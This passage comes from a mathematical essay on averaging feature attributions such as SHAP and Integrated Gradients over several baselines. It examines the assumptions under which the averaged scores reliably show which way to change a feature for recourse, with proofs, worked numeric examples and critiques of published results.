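Before combining the attributions, Decker and colleagues take absolute values and rescale each map so that its largest score is 1. This makes different methods comparable but removes the signs. The combined map can therefore show which features the network is sensitive to, but not whether an applicant should increase or decrease them.

### If the attributions came from different baselines

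The same optimisation would work if the $k$ methods were replaced by the $K$ single-baseline attributions of one method. These are already on a common scale, so the user could keep their signs. The proof of the sampling theorem assumes scores with absolute value at most 1, which holds for baseline Shapley values when the model's output is between 0 and 1. Integrated Gradients would again need a bound on the model's slope.

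Tran and colleagues' weights already depend on the input and the model in this way, but their rule scores each baseline separately, so it can't account for errors that cancel or coincide, as the cross terms do. Their results do suggest that some baselines can be dropped. When they removed every baseline whose weight was below a quarter of the mean, the average Deletion score went from 0.0428 to 0.0423 and Overlap from 0.4554 to 0.4558.

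Optimised weights would change with the model, so the impossibility theorem would not apply to them. However, no weights help when every baseline gives a score of zero.

To tune the weights for recourse, the user has to measure how the model responds to small changes in the feature and compare each mixture with the result. But that measurement is already the answer to the recourse question. In the product model at $(2,3)$, the measured slope for $x_1$ is 3. With the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(4,1)$, the optimiser would put all the weight on $(0,0)$ and return the same 3. With $(3,0)$ and $(4,1)$, the scores of $x_1$ are −1.5 and −4, so no choice of weights makes the average positive.

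## Assumptions that would make an averaged attribution reliable

The impossibility theorem assumes a rich model class, at least some baselines outside the neighbourhood of the input, and a user who sees only the averaged scores. If one of these assumptions is false, the theorem does not apply, but that alone does not make the score useful. With baselines at −0.25 and 0.25, for example, the theorem did not apply, yet a rising model and a falling model both scored zero. A guarantee requires a proof that the score gives the right answer under some assumption, and it helps only if someone can check that assumption.

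### A small model class

If the user knows that the model is linear, the averaged score is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,\big(x_j-\mathbb E[B_j]\big).$$

If the model is linear, dividing a feature's averaged score by the input's displacement from the mean baseline gives the coefficient $w_j$ exactly. The score has the same sign as $w_j$ only if the input lies above the mean baseline, and if the baselines are centred on the input, the score is zero whatever the coefficient. Linearity is easy to check, but anyone who can see that a model is linear can usually read off $w_j$ without an attribution.

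Bilodeau and colleagues show how little curvature it takes to make the sign misleading. Their models have the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where the user knows $n\ge2$ and $a$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. This class is far too small for the impossibility theorem. At the input $x=1$, completeness gives

$$\Phi=a\big(1-\mathbb E[B^n]\big)-\big(1-\mathbb E[B]\big),\qquad f'(1)=na-1 .$$

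Their Proposition 3.10 states that if $\mathbb E[B^n]$ lies between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs with probability between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof replaces the second bracket with 1, which assumes that the mean baseline is zero, a condition the proposition does not list. The score is then positive only for $a>1/(1-\mathbb E[B^n])$, which is more than 2, while the slope is positive for all $a>1/n$, which is at most ½. The signs therefore disagree at least for every $a$ between ½ and 2, and a standard normal variable falls in that range 28.6% of the time.

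Without the extra condition, the error can be much rarer. For example, with $n=2$, a mean baseline of 0.7 and a mean square of 0.6, the score is positive for $a>0.3/0.4=0.75$, so the signs disagree only when $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.75, which has a probability of about 8%. The figure of a quarter is correct when the mean baseline is zero or negative.

Even when the score's sign is not a reliable guide to the slope's sign, the score's value may still determine the slope. With $n=2$, a mean baseline of 0 and a mean square of 0.6 (for instance, two baselines at about ±0.77), the score is $\Phi=0.4a-1$ and the slope is $f'(1)=2a-1$. Eliminating $a$ gives $f'(1)=5\Phi+4$, so the slope is positive exactly when the score exceeds −0.8.

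| $a$ | Slope at the input | Averaged score | Verdict with threshold 0 | Verdict with threshold −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | falls | falls |
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 | falls (wrong) | rises |
| 2 | 3 | −0.2 | falls (wrong) | rises |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 | rises | rises |

A threshold of 0 gives the wrong verdict for every $a$ between 0.5 and 2.5, which is about 30% of the models. Moving the threshold to −0.8 removes all the errors.

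This works because the class has one unknown number and the score reveals it. A second unknown is enough to ruin it. For $f(t)=at^2+bt$ at any input $x$,

$$\Phi=a\big(x^2-\mathbb E[B^2]\big)+b\big(x-\mathbb E[B]\big),\qquad f'(x)=2ax+b .$$

The score determines the slope only if the score is a fixed multiple of the slope for all $a$ and $b$. That requires $x^2-\mathbb E[B^2]=2x(x-\mathbb E[B])$, which rearranges to $\mathbb E[(B-x)^2]=0$. Every baseline would then equal the input, and every score would be zero. For any other choice of baselines, a quadratic can have any combination of score and slope.

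A user might know the form of a model because it implements a published formula. But then the user can learn the same thing with less effort by querying the model directly. In the class $ax^n-x$, the output at $x=1$ is $a-1$, which gives $a$ without any baselines.

### Nearby baselines on one side of the input

Instead of a formula, the user may be willing to assume that the model is smooth. Let $\lambda$ be the slope of the output in feature $j$ at the input, and suppose that this slope changes at a rate of at most $M$ as the input moves:

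$$\Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(y)-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(z)\Big|\le M\,\|y-z\| .$$

Suppose also that every baseline is within distance $r$ of the input, measured over all features, and has a lower value of feature $j$ than the input.

With Integrated Gradients, the point at position $\alpha$ on the line from a baseline $B$ to $x$ is at a distance of $(1-\alpha)\|x-B\|$ from the input, so the slope there differs from $\lambda$ by at most $M$ times that distance. The mean slope along the line therefore differs from $\lambda$ by at most

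$$\int_0^1M(1-\alpha)\,\|x-B\|\,d\alpha=\tfrac12M\|x-B\|\le\tfrac12Mr .$$

If $\lambda > Mr/2$, the mean slope is positive for every baseline. The displacements $x_j-B_j$ are also positive, so every single-baseline score is positive, and so is their average. If $\lambda < -Mr/2$, all the scores are negative. The averaged score therefore has the right sign whenever $|\lambda| > Mr/2$.

The user does not know $\lambda$ in advance, but the same argument shows when to trust the score. Dividing it by the mean displacement gives a weighted average of the mean slopes, so

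$$\Big|\frac{\Phi_j}{x_j-\mathbb E[B_j]}-\lambda\Big|\le\tfrac12Mr .$$

Suppose $M=2$, $r=0.5$ and the mean displacement is 0.3. Dividing a score of 0.24 by the mean displacement gives a ratio of 0.8, so the slope is between 0.3 and 1.3 and the output rises. A score of 0.12 gives a ratio of 0.4 and a slope between −0.1 and 0.9, so the output could rise or fall.

The constant ½ is the best possible. The function $f(t)=0.5t+t^2$ has slope 0.5 at $t=0$, which equals $Mr/2$ for $M=2$ and $r=0.5$. Its output is 0 at both the input and the baseline −0.5, so its attribution is zero. For baseline Shapley values, a similar argument gives the slightly weaker limit $Mr/\sqrt2$, because each of the other features still has its baseline value half the time when feature $j$ switches.

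The one-sidedness matters as much as the smoothness, because displacements of opposite sign make the scores cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with two baselines, one with every feature at its mean and one with every feature at its minimum. The mean baseline generally did worse. A baseline at the minimum is never above the input, so the score has the same sign as the mean slope. With a baseline at the mean, the sign flips for all inputs below the mean, even in a linear model. These sign flips may explain part of the difference, though both baselines often gave results close to random guessing. On the tabular datasets, SHAP averaged over 100 training rows, so it typically had baselines on both sides of the input.

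There is also published theory on smooth models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider attributions that are complete for a given baseline $b$, give zero to features the model ignores, and respect weighted sums of models. They prove that, for every twice continuously differentiable model, such an attribution has the form

$$\phi_j(f,b,x)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\,(x_j-b_j)+\phi_j(R,b,x),$$

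where $R$ is what remains of the model after one subtracts its linear approximation at $x$. Averaging over baselines turns the first term into the slope times $x_j-\mathbb E[B_j]$, just as for a linear model.

They bound the size of the second term by $\tfrac12L_x\,p\,M$, where $p$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's maximum curvature on the unit cube, and $L_x$ limits how far the scores can move when the model's outputs change slightly. This bound is of little use for nearby baselines, because the first term shrinks as the baselines approach the input while the bound stays the same. It also doesn't cover Integrated Gradients with two or more features. The earlier function $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sin(100(x_1-x_2))$ never differs from the constant ½ by more than ½, yet its scores are 50 and −50, and they grow in size with the frequency. No finite $L_x$ exists, so the direct argument above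 should be used instead.

A user who can rely on smoothness and compute gradients does not need baselines. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough $\delta$, the plain gradient perfectly separates models that change by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ within the neighbourhood from models that change by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. Their proof chooses $\delta$ for one model at a time, but a worst-case guarantee needs one $\delta$ for the whole class, and no single $\delta$ works for all differentiable models. The bound $M$ makes a single $\delta$ possible. Within a distance $\delta$, the output differs from its linear approximation by at most $M\delta^2/2$. Models that change by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ therefore have slopes of at most $\varepsilon/2+M\delta/2$ in size, and the others have slopes of more than $\varepsilon-M\delta/2$. For $\delta\le\varepsilon/(2M)$ these ranges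 do not overlap, and comparing the gradient's size with $3\varepsilon/4$ classifies every model correctly.

Checking the baselines requires only a quick look at the data, but checking $M$ is hard. Trees and ReLU networks have no finite $M$ because their outputs jump or bend abruptly. For other networks, sampling slopes at many points can refute a proposed value of $M$ but cannot confirm it. Training the model to have low curvature is more promising, and Günther and colleagues cite accurate low-curvature image classifiers as evidence that this is possible.

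### A slope bound and few distant baselines

A slope bound $L$ limits how steep the model is but not how sharply it bends, so ReLU networks can satisfy it. In an additive model, the bound gives a guarantee if most of the baselines are close to the input in feature $j$.

As in the proof of the theorem, let $g$ be the model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood, let $C$ be the point of the neighbourhood nearest to the baseline value $B_j$, and let $D$ be the distance between $C$ and $B_j$. Define the central score of a behaviour as the score that it would get if the output stayed constant outside the neighbourhood:

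$$c(g)=g(x_j)-\mathbb E[g(C)] .$$

For a baseline inside the neighbourhood, $g$ already fixes the output. For a distant baseline, the output can differ from $g(C)$ by at most $LD$. If a share $m$ of the baselines is distant, and none of them is further than $d$ from the neighbourhood, the actual score satisfies

$$|\Phi_j-c(g)|\le L\,\mathbb E[D]\le mLd .$$

Two behaviours $g_0$ and $g_1$ therefore have separate ranges of possible scores if

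$$|c(g_0)-c(g_1)|>2mLd .$$

The user then compares the score with the midpoint between the two central scores. This comparison gives the right answer for every model in the class that shows one of the two behaviours.

Let $x=0$ and $\delta=1$, and suppose the question is whether the model follows $t$ or $-t$ near the input. The nearby baselines are uniform between −1 and 0, the distant ones lie between −3 and −1, and $L=1$, so $d=2$. The nearest point to each distant baseline is −1. If the model follows $t$, the nearby baselines have a mean output of −½, and the central score is $\tfrac12(1-m)+m=\tfrac12(1+m)$. If it follows $-t$, the central score is the negative of this. The gap between the two scores is therefore $1+m$, which has to exceed $4m$.

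| Distant share $m$ | Gap | $2mLd$ | Scores if rising | Scores if falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.25 to 1.75 | −1.75 to 0.25 |

With 10% distant baselines, the sign of the score settles the question. With 50%, the ranges overlap, and if all the distant baselines are at −3, some models have scores in the overlap. For example, suppose a model's output equals $t$ down to −1, then rises at a rate of 0.75 as $t$ falls further, reaching 0.5 at −3. Its mean output is $\tfrac12(-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0$, so both it and its mirror image score zero. The sign is guaranteed to settle the question whenever the share of distant baselines, $m$, is below one third.

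It covers only behaviours that are steep enough. If the model follows $0.2t$ or $-0.2t$ instead, the gap for $m=0.1$ shrinks to 0.22, which is less than $4m=0.4$. The nearby baselines also have to be on one side, as before. If they are uniform between −1 and 1, the gap is only $2m$, which never exceeds $4m$.

Bilodeau and colleagues remark that a slope bound alone does not get around their theorem, and the inequality shows why. Inside the neighbourhood, the output can change by at most $L\delta$ between $x_j$ and $C$, so no central score exceeds $L\delta$ in size and no gap between two central scores exceeds $2L\delta$. But models that are linear outside the neighbourhood, with slopes up to $L$, can produce every score in the range $c(g)\pm L\,\mathbb E[D]$. If the mean distance $\mathbb E[D]$ is at least $\delta$, the ranges of any two behaviours overlap. $L$ cancels out of this comparison,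 so making it smaller does not help.

Ordinary background data fail this condition. In most of their reported experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues used neighbourhoods that extended 10% of a feature's range to either side of the input. If the baselines are spread evenly over the range, $\mathbb E[D]$ exceeds 10% of the range for every input, from a minimum of 16% in the middle to 40.5% at the edge.

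A user can compute $m$, $d$ and $\mathbb E[D]$ from the list of baselines. Additivity and the slope bound are properties of the model, and are most believable if the developer built them in. Additivity matters because a baseline can be close in feature $j$ but distant in the others. In the product model at $(2,3)$, the baseline $(1.9,-10)$ is only 0.1 away in $x_1$, but the score for $x_1$ is $\tfrac12\times0.1\times(3-10)=-0.35$, although the slope in $x_1$ is 3. Direct queries give a guarantee that needs the slope bound but not additivity.

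### Baselines matched to the question

Restricting the baselines can give a guarantee that holds for every model. If all the baselines match the input in every feature except $j$, each single-baseline score is simply $f(x)-f(b)$, as before. Let $B^-$ be a random baseline with feature $j$ between $x_j-\delta$ and $x_j$, and $B^+$ one with feature $j$ between $x_j$ and $x_j+\delta$, both drawn from the distribution that defines the recourse question. Averaging the scores on each side and subtracting gives

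$$\big(f(x)-\mathbb E[f(B^-)]\big)-\big(f(x)-\mathbb E[f(B^+)]\big)=\mathbb E[f(B^+)]-\mathbb E[f(B^-)].$$

The right-hand side is exactly the contrast whose sign decides recourse. In the product model at $(2,3)$ with $\delta=1$ and uniform distributions:

- the lower baselines have a mean output of $3\times1.5=4.5$, so their averaged score is $6-4.5=1.5$;
- the upper baselines have a mean output of $3\times2.5=7.5$, so their averaged score is $6-7.5=-1.5$;
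- the difference is $1.5-(-1.5)=3$, so raising $x_1$ is better than lowering it.

Pooling the two sides with equal weight gives 0 instead, because it adds the two scores when answering the question requires subtracting them. No other weights would fix this for all models, since the weights in a baseline distribution cannot be negative.

Some questions need baselines on only one side of the input. For example, an applicant may ask whether earning up to 1,000 more would raise the model's output on average. The averaged score over the upper baselines, with its sign reversed, is $\mathbb E[f(B^+)]-f(x)$, which answers the question. This is the clearest case in which an averaged attribution provably works, because it makes no assumption about the model and the user can inspect the baselines. However, this amounts to querying the model directly, and the only advantage of the method is that existing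 attribution software can run it.

In the spurious-feature test, even a one-sided average can fail, because the output may rise at some baselines and fall by the same amount at others. Averaging the squared scores avoids the cancellation:

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-f(B))^2\big].$$

If the model is continuous and the baselines are spread over the whole neighbourhood, this is zero only if the output does not depend on the feature there. Bilodeau and colleagues used a related measure, the variance of the output over the neighbourhood rather than its largest change, to establish the correct answers in their experiments.

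Sometimes the user wants to know how an input compares with a group, not how the model behaves near that input. Albini, Dervovic and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, argue that a rejected loan applicant wants to know what separates them from similar applicants whom the model accepted. Their method, CF-SHAP, uses the applicant's nearest accepted neighbours in the training data as baselines, 100 of them in the main experiments. Using the whole training set instead may compare the applicant with many people who have mortgages and long credit histories, which the applicant cannot acquire soon.

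Because a Shapley value does not show which way to change a feature, Albini and colleagues add a "derived trend", which points from the applicant's value towards the mean of the accepted neighbours:

$$\tau_j=\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathbb E[B_j]-x_j\big).$$

Suppose a model rejects applicants whose predicted risk is above 0, and an applicant with $x=0$ has a risk of 0.5. The nearest accepted applicants have $x=2$ and $x=3$, both with a risk of −0.5. In one model, the risk falls steadily as $x$ goes from 0 to 2. In another, it first rises to 0.6 at $x=0.5$ and then falls. Both models give a score of 1 and an upward trend, which suggests increasing $x$. This is good advice under either model if the applicant can reach $x=2$. But if the applicant can only reach $x=0.5$, following it under the second model raises their risk from 0.5 to 0.6, and the score and trend can't be used to detect this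 because they are the same for both models.

Because the trend is an average, it can also point away from the nearest accepted applicants. Suppose the only accepted applicants near $x=0$ are at −1.2, −1 and 4. Their mean is 0.6, so the trend is upward and an applicant who follows it has to increase $x$ to 4, although a decrease of 1 would have been enough. Keeping the neighbours separate would have shown both options.

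Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP with boosted trees on two credit datasets and one on wine quality, using up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. They assumed that a user changes only the few top-scoring features that count against them, in the direction of the trend, and measured how large a change flips the decision. On all three datasets, CF-SHAP led to the smaller change more often than not when compared with SHAP using the whole training set, rows with the opposite label, or rows with the opposite prediction as baselines. Its advantage tended to grow when the user could change more features.

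These results support matching baselines to the question, but they do not isolate the effect of doing so. Ordinary SHAP does not indicate which way to change a feature, so the researchers gave it one fixed direction per feature, based on the feature's correlation with the target in the training data. CF-SHAP chose directions separately for each applicant, and some of the improvement may come from these individual directions, which do not depend on the Shapley values.

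### When an explanation is informative

The guarantees so far each concern one question. The broader standard of Günther and colleagues, under which an informative explanation narrows down what the model could be, compares two subsets of a model class $\mathcal F$:

- $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ contains the models in $\mathcal F$ that give the observed output at $x$;
- $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ contains the models in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ for which the observed explanation is also valid.

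Günther and colleagues measure the complexity of each set by how well its functions can fit random labels. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$, toss a coin to give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and find the function that matches the labels best. The expected quality of this match is the Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_{x,\sigma}\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Big].$$

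An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$. Ruling out a few odd functions is not enough, because the remaining functions may still be able to fit any labels.

The earlier negative result for SHAP concerns marginal SHAP and decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores depend on the mean output and on outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep tree can fit any finite sample with leaves so small that they avoid all those points, and still have the required mean. The result holds even for additive models whose component functions are deep trees, although SHAP recovers each component's contribution exactly in such models. The argument is simpler with a finite set of baselines. The scores then depend on finitely many mixtures of input and baseline values, and a deep tree can match the original model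 at those mixtures while taking any values at the sampled points. This argument applies to the attribution for each baseline as well as to their mean.

For gradients, the negative result extends to the class of all polynomials. It holds even for functions that stay within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a straight line, because the gradient at one point may come from a tiny, steep ripple rather than the overall trend.

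In this last case, distant baselines are an advantage. Suppose the model never differs by more than $\varepsilon$ from a linear function with coefficients $w_j$. Whenever baseline Shapley switches feature $j$, the output changes by $w_j(x_j-b_j)$, give or take $2\varepsilon$. Averaging over baselines and dividing by the mean displacement gives

$$\Big|\frac{\Phi_j}{x_j-\mathbb E[B_j]}-w_j\Big|\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{|x_j-\mathbb E[B_j]|}.$$

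With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a mean displacement of 2, the averaged score determines the coefficient to within 0.01, whereas the gradient could be anything. The coefficient is also the right guide to any change in the feature that is larger than $2\varepsilon/|w_j|$. The assumption is strong, but it describes a model for which averaging over distant baselines is better than looking at the immediate surroundings. (Integrated Gradients has no such guarantee with several features, since it adds up the slopes of the ripples.)

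Günther and colleagues also prove that restricting the model class can restore informativeness. Gradients are informative for linear functions with bounded coefficients, for polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients, and for functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a rate of at most $\beta$. The last condition resembles the smoothness assumption above. They leave open how small $\beta$ must be in practice, but for the sign of a slope, the earlier bound of $Mr/2$ gives one answer. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth if $n$ is large enough. It is also informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, if the data can fall in every cell. If two features are always equal in the data, only the diagonal cells are occupied, and SHAP can become uninformative again because the function's outputs in the empty cells can produce any scores.

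An informative attribution can still be insufficient for recourse. Suppose one feature has three equally likely cells, the input is in the middle one, and the output there is 0. By completeness, a score of 0 means that the outputs in the left and right cells add up to zero. This constraint makes the score informative. If two sampled points fall in the outer cells, one in each, $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ can match any labels, whereas $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ can do so only if the labels differ. But the outputs $(-1,0,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ both remain possible, and they call for opposite changes to the feature, so the score determines the mean output but not the direction of change needed. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

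The other way to restore informativeness is to add information to the explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius and a number $\kappa$ such that, within that radius of the input, the explanations of any two points differ by at most $\kappa$ times the distance between them. They prove that this makes gradients informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes. For averaged attributions, completeness turns stability into a statement about the output. With a fixed baseline distribution, the mean output over the baselines cancels, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

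$$|f(y)-f(z)|=\Big|\sum_{j=1}^p\big(\Phi_j(f,\mu,y)-\Phi_j(f,\mu,z)\big)\Big|\le\sqrt p\,\kappa\,\|y-z\| .$$

With nine features and $\kappa=0.1$, moving any feature by 0.5 within the stable region changes the output by at most 0.15. If only responses of 0.2 or more matter, this bound rules out a response that matters in the spurious-feature test, for any model and with any interactions. It can't show which direction is better, because it is the same for rising and falling outputs.

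Neither the radius nor $\kappa$ can be worked out from a single list of scores. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) conclude in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever provides the explanation should supply such guarantees, with plain instructions on what the recipient may infer. In one example, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, the applicant learns that savings of 100 DM would have secured the loan. The applicant also learns from the card that any larger amount would do, provided they do not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could overturn the result. The bank can derive all of this from the tree, but an applicant given only an averaged score for savings could derive none of it.
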